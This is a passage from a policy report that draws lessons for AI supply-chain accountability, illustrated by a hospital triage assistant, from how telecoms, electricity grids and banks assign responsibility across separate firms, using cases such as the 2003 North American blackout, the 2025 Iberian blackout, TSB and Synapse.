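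The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) describes how the Custodian logs outage notices, passes information between carriers and emergency services, and can demand information from firms, while ACMA investigates and enforces. In September 2025, a Samsung phone on another carrier's network failed to reach Triple Zero. The carriers had detected no outage and attributed the failure to outdated software on the phone. The Custodian asked whether other phones might have the same problem, and the investigations that followed found a fault in a group of older Samsung models. About 49,000 of those phones could not be repaired.

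This is the department's account of its own success, but the method would also suit AI incidents. The hospital, the software company and the developer could each examine one patient's case and conclude that its own part had worked. A body that can question all three would be more likely to ask whether the same failure could happen elsewhere.

Australian carriers must also identify phones that can't call Triple Zero, warn their owners and stop serving those phones. This resembles Part 68, except that it protects the caller instead of the network. Carriers blocked around 276,000 devices after closing their 3G networks in October 2024. The Samsung fault became known a year later, so a phone that appears to work when it joins the network may still fail in rare conditions.

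After a major outage, carriers must also try to contact people whose emergency calls failed, and refer those they can't reach to the emergency services. When a Telstra network failure in 2026 stopped more than 600 Triple Zero calls, the company made 639 checks and found seven people who needed help, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*. AI rules on reporting to regulators do much less for people already harmed. A hospital that discovered a fault in its triage assistant could use the logs to find patients whose urgency had been rated too low, and some of them might still benefit from treatment.

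Optus had another outage on 11 September 2026, which lasted 76 minutes and disrupted some emergency calls, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026).

### A duty that stays with the service

In the United States and Australia, the firm that offers the service remains responsible even if it hires a contractor. Washington State's rules make each provider responsible for the reliability of the part of the 911 system it controls, even if it subcontracts some functions. In Australia, carriers and the companies that sell phone service must ensure that emergency calls get through.

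Applied to the triage chain, this would make the software company answerable for the assistant's suggestions, whoever supplied the model. Someone would then be responsible even if the companies disputed whose fault a failure was. But the duty wouldn't give the software company control over the model. CenturyLink, a large company with a contract going back ten years, could not repair Intrado's hub and had to accept Intrado's design decisions. A start-up with an API account would have far less influence over the model's developer.

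Cobbe and colleagues' warning about downstream firms that can't meet their duties therefore applies here too. The FCC responded by telling primary providers to keep meaningful controls over their subcontractors. For AI, that would work only if developers also had duties, such as giving notice of changes and supplying the records needed to trace a fault. Intrado's small share of the 2014 penalties shows that a regulator can treat the firm with the defective software lightly if it counts only that firm's direct customers.

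### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A telephone socket has a fixed specification, so an engineer can check its voltage against the permitted level and get the same result tomorrow. Some features of a connection to an AI model can be tested the same way, including the model version, the response time and whether the output is one of the permitted urgency categories. A standard test for these would be worth having. But it could not establish that the category was right for a tired, nauseous patient, because the correct answer depends on the patient and the model may respond differently to small changes in wording.

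AI also differs from telecoms in where the harm falls. Part 68 protected a shared network from the devices customers attached to it. An integrator's product seldom damages the developer's model, but the model can harm the product's users. Lawrence draws a related distinction between telephone networks, which are "passive pipes" that carry what people say, and generative models, which produce the content themselves.

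A failed call is also much easier to recognise than a bad suggestion. Each call either connected or didn't, so ACMA could allege 1,005 separate breaches and Intrado's alarm could check the success rate every 15 minutes. When the triage assistant underrates a heart attack, the software records a quick, well-formed answer, and the error may become clear only hours later. No one could meet a duty to get every suggestion right, so regulators would have to set acceptable error rates for particular groups of patients and make someone measure them.

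Published comparisons of the two industries have focused on competition. Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that a large developer could use restrictive licences much as Bell used its attachment ban, and that standard interfaces might help independent application makers. He also notes that American mobile carriers answer thousands of requests a day from law enforcement agencies, so an industry with several competitors can still cooperate on security. This is somewhat reassuring for the unbundled chain, but answering a request for phone records is easier than finding out which of five firms caused an emergency call to fail.

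*Governing the AI transition* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, draws on the 1996 law that opened American telephone markets to competition. It proposes that regulators first guarantee fair access to computing power, models and distribution, and then oversee safety, on the grounds that nobody can audit a system they can't see or test. That order seems mistaken for safety, because an inspector can have access to a model without competitors having it too, as the AI Office already can under EU law. The 2014 outage also happened in a market that had been opened to specialist firms, and the number of firms made the fault harder to find.

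TCS's method may be more useful to an AI integrator than either proposal. A hospital could regularly check whether patients the assistant rated as low urgency later needed intensive care. The check would come too late for some patients, and a rare error might take months to detect. But the hospital could begin without the developer's permission or access to the model.

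## Energy: a named owner for every grid reliability task

In telecoms, the firm that offers a service is responsible for all of it, even when a contractor controls the faulty part. North America's electricity rules instead list the tasks that keep the grid running and name a company responsible for each one. Compliance with grid reliability standards was voluntary until after a blackout in August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people.

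### From one utility to many firms

For most of the twentieth century, a typical American utility owned power stations, long-distance transmission lines and the local wires into homes. Its operators constantly matched generation to demand because the grid could store very little electricity. If voltage sagged in one city, they could order a nearby power station to run even when a distant one was cheaper. The same company bore the cost and got the benefit, so it had little need to define voltage support as a service or price it.

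In 1996, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened utilities' transmission lines to competitors. Its Order 888 required utilities to carry other companies' power on the same terms as their own, and to charge separately for generation and transmission. Order 889 required them to publish how much capacity their lines had available, and to separate the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power, so that the sales staff couldn't exploit inside knowledge of the grid.

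Many utilities sold their power stations in the years after the orders, though the orders didn't force them to. In several regions, utilities handed control of their lines to independent system operators, which run grids they don't own. Order 888 also named six supporting services for utilities to offer alongside transmission, including voltage control and reserve generation. Work that a single control room had arranged by giving instructions now had to be defined and priced, and it needed a company to do it.

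### Three trees and a silent alarm

FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio and had primary responsibility for its reliability. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for 37 local grid operators, including FirstEnergy. It watched a wider region and helped to manage emergencies.

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule. The system must survive the sudden loss of its most important line or power station, and operators then have 30 minutes to prepare it for the next loss. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) established that the grid still met this rule at 3:05pm that day and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

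| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14pm | FirstEnergy's alarm system stops working, and its operators don't notice |
| 3:05pm | A high-voltage line touches an overgrown tree and shuts down |
| 3:32pm and 3:41pm | Two more high-voltage lines fail in the same way |
| From 3:39pm | Smaller lines in northern Ohio overload and fail |
| 4:06pm | Another major line shuts down, and the failures start to spread beyond Ohio |
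| 4:10pm | Lines and power stations shut down across the north-eastern United States and Ontario |

The blackout affected eight states and Ontario, an area with 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

Many of the failures were inside FirstEnergy. It had let trees grow too close to its lines, had never properly studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to voltage problems, and had no backup for its monitoring tools. Its computer staff and control-room operators had no effective procedure for telling each other about faults.

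Other failures occurred between organisations:

- MISO's monitoring software had no live data from a line belonging to another company, Dayton Power and Light. This prevented MISO from noticing FirstEnergy's problems earlier.
- MISO was monitoring important lines with out-of-date data, so it didn't see that FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 rule.
- FirstEnergy hadn't signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO lacked the authority that a coordinator was supposed to have.
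- MISO and PJM, the coordinator for a neighbouring utility, had no joint procedure for dealing with a danger that one of them spotted in the other's area.

The Task Force thought MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to act even without a signed agreement. That seems right as a matter of duty. But although MISO had the title of coordinator, it lacked clear authority to do the job, and it could hardly have given a useful order about a danger it didn't have the information to see.

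The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the standards, had assessed the arrangements between MISO and PJM in advance and provisionally approved them. It knew that its rules were vague about which of a coordinator's functions local operators could take over, but had been slow to fix them. After the blackout, NERC identified seven violations of its standards, four by FirstEnergy and three by the coordinators, but had no power to penalise any of them.

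### The register and its rules

The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also wanted NERC to be funded in a way that kept it independent of the companies it oversaw, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Congress provided for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC then chose NERC to write and enforce them, subject to FERC's approval. The first 83 became binding in June 2007, and the maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation.

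NERC's *functional model* separates the work into roles, so that a standard can apply to whoever performs a task, whatever kind of company it is. The main roles include:

| Role | Main task |
|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Watch a wide region and order others to act when necessary |
| Balancing authority | Match generation to demand |
| Transmission operator | Run the lines and set voltage targets |
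| Generator operator | Run a power station and meet those targets |
| Transmission owner or generator owner | Maintain the equipment |

The model is only a guide, and the standards create the duties. NERC and its regional bodies register the companies that perform each role. An integrated utility may hold most of the roles, while an independent power producer may be only a generator owner and operator. NERC's procedures are meant to ensure that every area has a company for each required task, without needless duplication. Two companies that share a role can divide its requirements only through a written agreement that specifies which company is responsible for each one.

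The voltage standard for power stations, VAR-002, is a good example of how precise the duties can be. In version 4.1, it works roughly as follows:

1. The transmission operator gives the power station a target for voltage or for the reactive power that controls it.
2. The generator operator keeps the station's automatic voltage regulator switched on and meets the target, as far as the equipment allows.
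3. If the regulator stops working or changes status, the generator operator must tell the transmission operator within 30 minutes, unless it has restored the regulator by then.
4. If the generator operator can't follow an instruction to change the voltage, it must explain why.

An auditor can check these steps against the station's records. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to tell the triage company within 30 minutes of changing a safety filter. The company would then at least know when to look for changes in the assistant's suggestions.

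### Texas and the missing gas suppliers

A winter storm in February 2021 exposed a gap in the register. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had to order power cuts to prevent a complete collapse. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts, according to a joint inquiry that FERC, NERC and its regional bodies published that November. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. State health officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

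Across Texas and neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units had a total of 4,124 outages, drops in output or failed starts. Freezing caused 44.2% of them, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused 31.4%. NERC's register included the companies that ran the power stations but not the gas producers and processors that supplied them, because NERC's authority covers only the electricity system. Within Texas, separate state commissions regulated gas production and electricity.

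Many gas facilities, in turn, needed electricity to operate. The inquiry found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed had no protection from the power cuts, so when grid companies disconnected customers to save the grid, they also cut off some of the gas that power stations needed.

Adding gas suppliers to the register would not have been enough. The frozen power stations belonged to registered companies, but no binding NERC standard required them to prepare their equipment for extreme cold. FERC and NERC staff had recommended such preparations after a similar storm in 2011. After the 2021 disaster, Texas legislators ordered a map of the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities it depends on.

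### Spain's dispute over voltage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off about 55 million people, mainly in Spain and Portugal. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), it was the first major blackout caused by excessive voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so each region needs its own equipment to control it.

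In the half-hour before the blackout, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, dealt with two periods of unstable power swings. It reconnected lines, reduced exports and disconnected some equipment that absorbed reactive power. These steps calmed the swings but raised the voltage. From 12:32:57, groups of wind and solar plants in the south and west shut down, cutting about 2,000 megawatts of generation in some 20 seconds. Each shutdown removed more equipment that absorbed reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and triggered further shutdowns. By 12:33:24, Spain and Portugal had lost power.

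Responsibility for voltage was spread across several parties. The table draws on Bialek and on the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Party | Its part in controlling voltage | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica | Schedule enough suitable power stations and switch the grid's own equipment | Only ten conventional stations were providing support. Staff switched the equipment by hand, too slowly for the sudden rise. |
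| Conventional power stations | Absorb or supply reactive power as required at least 75% of the time | Some fell short, though some may have had exemptions. They faced no financial consequence, and the rules didn't specify how they should respond to rapid changes. |
| Wind and solar plants | Keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output | This ratio meant that they couldn't respond to changes in voltage. |
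| Generators in general | Stay connected while voltage is within the permitted range | Many had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. |

The Spanish government found fault with both Red Eléctrica and the conventional generators, after which Red Eléctrica and an association of utilities blamed each other, the Energy Institute reported. Red Eléctrica maintained in its own report that conventional power stations were required to control voltage dynamically. Some electricity companies complained of a "regulatory vacuum", but Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, denied that there was one, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*.

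The panel's findings partly support both sides. Power stations that missed the 75% mark without an exemption broke an existing rule. But a power station could meet that rule over a whole month and still do too little in the 90 seconds that mattered. The companies' complaint about the missing standard for rapid changes was therefore reasonable, though it doesn't excuse those that missed the existing standard.

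The panel deliberately left liability to national authorities. Its 49 members included staff from Red Eléctrica and the CNMC, but its leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators that the blackout hadn't affected, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The CNMC began penalty proceedings in April 2026 and by early December had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements. The cases it classed as very serious include those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

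Three weeks before the blackout, staff at a control centre in Seville told Red Eléctrica that they had a "brutal problem" with voltage, according to recordings described in Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*. The complaint was about low voltage, so it didn't predict the events of 28 April, but it was a sign that voltage control in general needed attention. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to help control voltage.

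### Whether separation itself harms reliability

If splitting up utilities makes grids less reliable, that would count against relying on chains of separate firms in AI. The 2003 blackout is limited evidence that it does. FirstEnergy's neglected trees and failed alarm had little to do with competition. The Task Force also ruled out high power flows across the region and weak voltage support from independent producers as direct causes, both of which critics might have linked to unbundling. But it concluded that industry changes had disrupted the old incentives and responsibilities so much that voluntary standards no longer worked.

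Spain and Portugal both separate their grid operators from their generators. Portugal requires wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that its grid had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought it down. This suggests that assigning voltage control mattered more than separating the firms. But this is only one comparison, and Portugal also keeps voltage within tighter limits, which may explain some of the difference.

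In the Texas storm, power cuts were much smaller in the two neighbouring grids than in ERCOT, peaking at about 2,700 megawatts in one and 700 in the other. Many utilities in those grids were still integrated, but it is hard to tell from this whether integration helped, because the grids could also import large amounts of power from further east, while ERCOT has only small links to other grids.

The best argument for integration is that separation can discourage investment in power stations. Howell, Meade and O'Connor (2009), in *Structural Separation versus Vertical Integration*, reviewed countries that had separated generation from retail sales. A power station takes many years to pay for itself, so its owner wants long contracts. A retailer prefers short ones because a rival could undercut it if wholesale prices fell. Even in fairly active markets, contracts commonly lasted no more than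 about three years, which made new power stations harder to finance. In New Zealand, the main independent retailer lost heavily when wholesale prices soared and had to sell its customers to generators.

An AI developer could face the same problem when deciding whether to pay for expensive tests of its model in emergency medicine, if its triage customers could leave after a year. But Howell and colleagues base their argument on contracts and company failures, and don't compare how often outages occurred. They also discuss combining generation with retail, while the failures in Ohio and Spain mostly involved running the grid. On this evidence, separation requires firms to write down and enforce arrangements that a single company could settle internally, but it isn't harmful in itself.

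### A task register for the triage assistant

The legal roles in AI statutes give each type of firm a bundle of duties. A task register would start from the work and name a particular firm for each item. MISO's experience suggests that the register should also record what information the owner needs and what power it must have. A register for the triage assistant might look like this:

| Task | Owner | Information it must receive | Power it must have |
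|---|---|---|---|
| Find patients whose urgency the assistant underrated | Hospital | Suggestions, nurses' decisions and later diagnoses | To send its findings to both suppliers despite confidentiality clauses |
| Compare error rates between hospitals | Software company | Monthly counts from every hospital | To require the counts as a condition of use |
| Approve a new version of the model | Software company | Early access and a list of known changes | To keep the old version until the new one passes |
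| Warn of changes to filters or hidden instructions | Developer | Which customers use the model for medical purposes | To contact those customers' safety staff directly |
| Lead the investigation of a serious error | Software company | Matching records from the hospital and the developer | To make both preserve their records |
| Suspend the assistant in an emergency | Hospital | Warnings from both suppliers | To stop at once, without paying a penalty |
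| Triage patients while the assistant is off | Hospital | Expected length of the interruption | To call in extra nurses |

Some tasks need more than one organization. To protect patients who have heart attacks without chest pain, the developer might measure errors in each new version, the software company might maintain the rule that sends these patients to a senior nurse, and the hospital might keep one on duty. A written agreement should name the owner of each part and cover awkward cases, such as a night shift with no senior nurse. The CNMC (2026) similarly wants precisely defined responsibilities for the lines that connect several power producers to the Spanish grid.

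The gas shortage in Texas is a reason to look beyond the three firms. The assistant might also depend on the cloud company that hosts the model, the supplier of the hospital's patient records and the hospital's own network. If the records system sent a patient's age incorrectly, the suggestion could be wrong even though all three registered firms had done their jobs. The software company could find such dependencies by asking, for each input, what would happen if it was missing, late or false.

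The firms would also need to practise for outages. Some of the Spanish power stations meant to restart the grid after the blackout were unavailable, and Red Eléctrica had to use others. The CNMC found that the recovery was fast and effective but that nobody had ever fully tested the procedure, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). A hospital could switch the assistant off for an hour at a quiet time to see whether its nurses can manage without it.

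A register also creates paperwork, and firms may concentrate on completing it. The Task Force criticised NERC's standards for being administrative and technical more often than results-based. A small software company might have time to fill in a long register or to study its errors, but not both. A short list of tasks that could seriously harm patients would be more useful than a complete inventory.

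### Shared measures and a central operator

Everyone on the same grid can measure the same frequency, which in North America should be close to 60 cycles a second. A drop means that demand exceeds generation, and a control room can see it almost immediately. Engineers also have numerical limits for voltage and for the load on each line. Triage nurses and the triage assistant have no comparable measure, and doctors may disagree about the right urgency category.

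Grids also have an operator that can monitor a whole region and give orders to separate companies within seconds. No organisation does this for AI. The EU's AI Office can demand information about a model and restrict its sale, but it doesn't continuously monitor the products that use the model. If a model is used in a medical product, the developer hosting it sees the requests but usually can't see the patients they concern.

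A central operator wouldn't solve everything. Red Eléctrica's measures against the power swings followed a protocol agreed with France, and they worked but made the voltage problem worse. An organisation with similar authority over thousands of AI products could spread one mistake to all of them. Engineers also have much less experience with AI than with power grids. Bialek estimates that traditional power systems took about 100 years to mature, and warns that engineers don't yet fully understand grids in which software-controlled equipment is replacing conventional generators.

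Hospitals could adopt the N-1 rule without waiting for a central operator or an agreed measure of triage quality. After losing the AI model, a hospital would have a set time to prepare for a second failure, such as the loss of its patient records. At 3:05pm on the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's grid could withstand the loss of one line, but its operators didn't know they had lost one, so they didn't prepare to lose another.

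## Finance: banks that stay responsible for what they outsource

Financial regulators start with the firm that holds a licence, whereas the electricity rules start with a list of tasks and assign an owner to each. A bank may hire another company to run its computers or keep its records, but it remains responsible to its customers and regulator for the result. Regulators had to learn how to supervise banking groups that did most of the work themselves before they applied this rule to chains of separate firms.

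### One supervisor for the whole group

A large bank often belongs to a group that also contains an insurer, a broker and a computing company, each a separate legal entity. Under *consolidated supervision*, one authority examines the whole group as well as its parts. Suppose a parent company has €100 million of its own money and invests all of it in a bank it owns. The parent and the bank each have €100 million of capital when examined separately, but together they have only €100 million to absorb losses. A supervisor who sees just one of them could miss this.

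A divided structure helped the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) conceal huge losses and frauds until regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. Different auditors checked the two banks until 1987, and no authority was responsible for the whole group. A year after the closure, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, said that a capable home authority should supervise every international banking group on a consolidated basis. It also said that other countries could restrict banks without such an authority.

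A supervisor with the right powers can still fail if it misjudges the risks. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which mostly dealt with savings banks, supervised the whole AIG insurance group because AIG owned a savings bank. The agency badly misjudged the risks of one AIG unit, which sold contracts that promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. In September 2008 the group needed an $85 billion emergency loan. The agency's acting director later told Congress that it should have made AIG stop selling the contracts sooner.

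### Outsourcing under a named manager

Under British rules, a financial firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. Lawyers call this kind of responsibility *non-delegable*. The firm must choose the supplier carefully, monitor its work, ensure that both the firm and its regulator can access records, and be able to end the arrangement without disrupting its customers. It can sue the supplier for breaking the contract, but it still answers to the regulator for the outsourced work.

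Since 2016, Britain's senior managers regime has also made individual senior managers at banks responsible for specific functions. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is in charge of what. One person is normally responsible for operations and technology, including work done by suppliers. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, a regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

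TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, is one example of this arrangement. In April 2018, it moved its customers to a new computer platform built and run by SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish banking group. The data moved successfully, but the platform failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly. TSB didn't return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

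In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised SABIS adequately. SABIS depended on many subcontractors, and TSB had relied too readily on SABIS's assurances that everyone would be prepared.

TSB still needed to check SABIS's claims even though the two companies had the same owner. Holding a named manager responsible also meant that Abarca could not excuse himself by blaming SABIS's platform. His penalty was small compared with TSB's, though, and came five years after the failure. It is hard to tell how much the prospect of such a penalty changes managers' behaviour.

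For an AI product, a manager's reasonable steps might include testing it on the bank's own customers, refusing unexplained updates and keeping a way to work without it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported that no firm had asked to change the regime's accountability model. Mills agreed that the regime's model still applied, but found accountability harder to trace where AI models change over time and firms depend on outside developers.

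### The bank had the money and Synapse had the ledger

Synapse Financial Technologies was an American company that connected consumer apps to banks. The savings app Yotta, for instance, showed users their balance and a statement that a federally insured bank held the money. The bank typically held many people's savings in a pooled account, and Synapse's ledger recorded how much belonged to each person.

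| Organisation | What it held | What regulators could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | The relationship with the customer | Misleading claims and other breaches of consumer law |
| Synapse | The ledger that split the pooled money between customers | Services it performed for banks, and consumer-law breaches, but it had no bank licence |
| Synapse's brokerage subsidiary | Accounts for some customers' cash from late 2023 | Its conduct as a broker, under securities regulators |
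| Partner banks, including Evolve and Lineage | The money | The whole bank, under federal and state banking regulators |

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and a planned sale collapsed. In May, Evolve lost access to Synapse's records and froze payments. Across the chain, more than 100,000 people could not access about $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee and a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), found that the banks' holdings did not match the customer balances in the ledger. She reported a shortfall of between $65 million and $96 million. Synapse's estate couldn't afford the forensic work needed to explain it, and Synapse's founder and Evolve blamed each other.

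Deposit insurance did not help because the FDIC pays when an insured bank fails, and here the banks stayed open while the company between them and their customers failed. Evolve began returning money in November 2024, after its own reconciliation. CNBC reported that one Yotta customer with savings of about $280,000 was offered $500.

Regulators had already seen problems at the banks. The FDIC issued an order against Lineage over its technology partnerships in January 2024, three months before the bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve acted against Evolve that June, citing weaknesses its examiners had found in 2023, and said its action was independent of the Synapse case. The rule that a bank answers for its partners let regulators discipline the banks, but it didn't produce an accurate ledger or get people their savings back.

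In September 2024, the FDIC proposed that banks holding such pooled accounts keep records of each owner's balance and reconcile them every business day. If another company kept the records, the bank would need direct and continuous access to them, even after that company became insolvent. The FDIC had not finalised the proposal a year later. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against Synapse for failing to keep adequate records. It sought a penalty of $1 because the company had nothing left. The penalty allowed the bureau to consider paying victims from a fund of penalties collected in other cases.

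A hospital could end up in a similar position if the triage software company alone stored the assistant's suggestions and then went bankrupt. The hospital might be unable to work out which patients' urgency the assistant had underrated. A version of the FDIC proposal would have the hospital keep its own copy of the suggestions and check regularly that it matched the supplier's. That would be cheaper than rebuilding the record afterwards, and wouldn't require the hospital to understand the model.

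### Many banks, few suppliers

Keeping a bank responsible for what it outsources works best when the bank can inspect, negotiate with and replace its supplier. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and FCA suggests that many firms can't do this with AI. Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, and more than half had difficulty applying their usual model checks to vendors' models.

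凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that about 100 firms completed the whole survey and that they assessed their own knowledge. It also reports that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. When the regulators asked in 2024, the top three suppliers' share was 73% for cloud services and 44% for models, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. These figures count relationships, so they don't show how much of a bank's operations would stop if one supplier failed.

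If 500 banks each spend £200,000 testing the same model, they spend £100 million between them, much of it on the same tests, and no single bank has enough bargaining power to make the developer fix the problems those tests find. A shared examination could cost far less and be more thorough. Each bank would still need to test its own use of the model, because a model that drafts letters well might be poor at spotting customers in financial difficulty.

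Banks' separate contingency plans can also fail at the same time. If 60% of banks use one developer and 30% use another, the second may be the backup for every bank that uses the first. If the first developer's service stops, demand on the second could triple within an hour. Each plan might look sensible on its own, and a supervisor would see the problem only by comparing the plans.

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. For AI, Mills is also concerned that banks using similar models or data could make the same mistake at the same time. If a widely used model began to underestimate the risk of certain loans, hundreds of banks could lend too much while all their computers worked normally.

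### Supervising the supplier as well

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, first tries to strengthen the bank's position, then adds oversight of suppliers. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. It must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and the contracts must cover matters such as where the supplier handles data, how it will help after an incident and when the bank can end the contract. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit, and an exit plan that gives it enough time to move.

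Regulators use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that they designated 19 as critical in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. European overseers can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €365 billion, the maximum is €10 million a day.

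The overseers have less power to act on what they find. A supplier can decline a recommendation and explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using its service, but this threat would be hard to carry out against a cloud provider that hundreds of banks can't quickly replace. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

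Britain's critical third parties regime is narrower. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then set and enforce resilience rules for those services. Designated suppliers must test how they would cope with severe disruptions, report incidents and assess their own compliance.

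| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | January 2025 | January 2025, once the Treasury designates a supplier |
| Suppliers designated | 19 in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five more in November 2026 |
| Main power over suppliers | Inspections and recommendations | Binding resilience rules |
| Responsibility of the financial firm | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first four companies the UK Treasury designated as critical third parties were units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November 2026, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, and the EU's 2025 list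 included no company whose main business is developing AI models.

Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but British oversight covers only the resilience of specific services that matter to the whole financial system. Under this regime, a regulator could ask whether a service would survive the loss of a data centre, but would have much less reason to ask whether a model hosted on it treats elderly borrowers fairly.

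Leaving out the model developers may be defensible for now. The 2026 survey found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy, so losing a model might inconvenience many banks without stopping payments. That could change quickly. Today 40% of firms rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and Wraight reported that the share rises to 63% when firms look one to three years ahead. A regulator will need to know which important tasks depend on each model before the dependence becomes dangerous. From 2027, British firms will have to report more about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

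### Parliament presses and Mills reports

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. It called for AI and cloud suppliers to come under the critical third parties regime by the end of the year, for stress tests involving AI, and for FCA guidance on what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm that AI causes.

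Breeden rejected the "wait and see" description on behalf of the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In April, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was still complaining that the regime's powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Her complaint was fair at the time, because the rules had been in force for 15 months without a designation. The Treasury has since acted on cloud suppliers, but not on specialist AI developers. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

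The Mills Review followed in July, after 140 written submissions. Mills considered the overall framework sound and did not propose separate AI rules for banks. The largest change he wanted was in supervision. He thought regulators should monitor the whole system, including shared models and infrastructure, as well as checking individual firms, and should use AI tools to look for patterns that no firm could see alone.

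This would address the problem of 500 banks using the same faulty model, provided the banks reported their results in a comparable form. Mills also wants the FCA to ask the government for stronger powers over critical third parties, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. A supervisor that detects a common fault also needs the power to order someone to repair it.

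The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models exposed another limit on powers over foreign developers. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. A British designation would not have kept the models available, because the decision belonged to the US government. The designation could have required the supplier to plan for the loss of service, and banks would have needed plans too.

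The British government has since sought wider authority. In October, it proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). An inspection could reveal a dangerous model before British firms relied on it. But if a company had no staff or assets in Britain, the government would probably have to enforce its demands by restricting the company's access to British customers.

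### What American regulators have asked of banks

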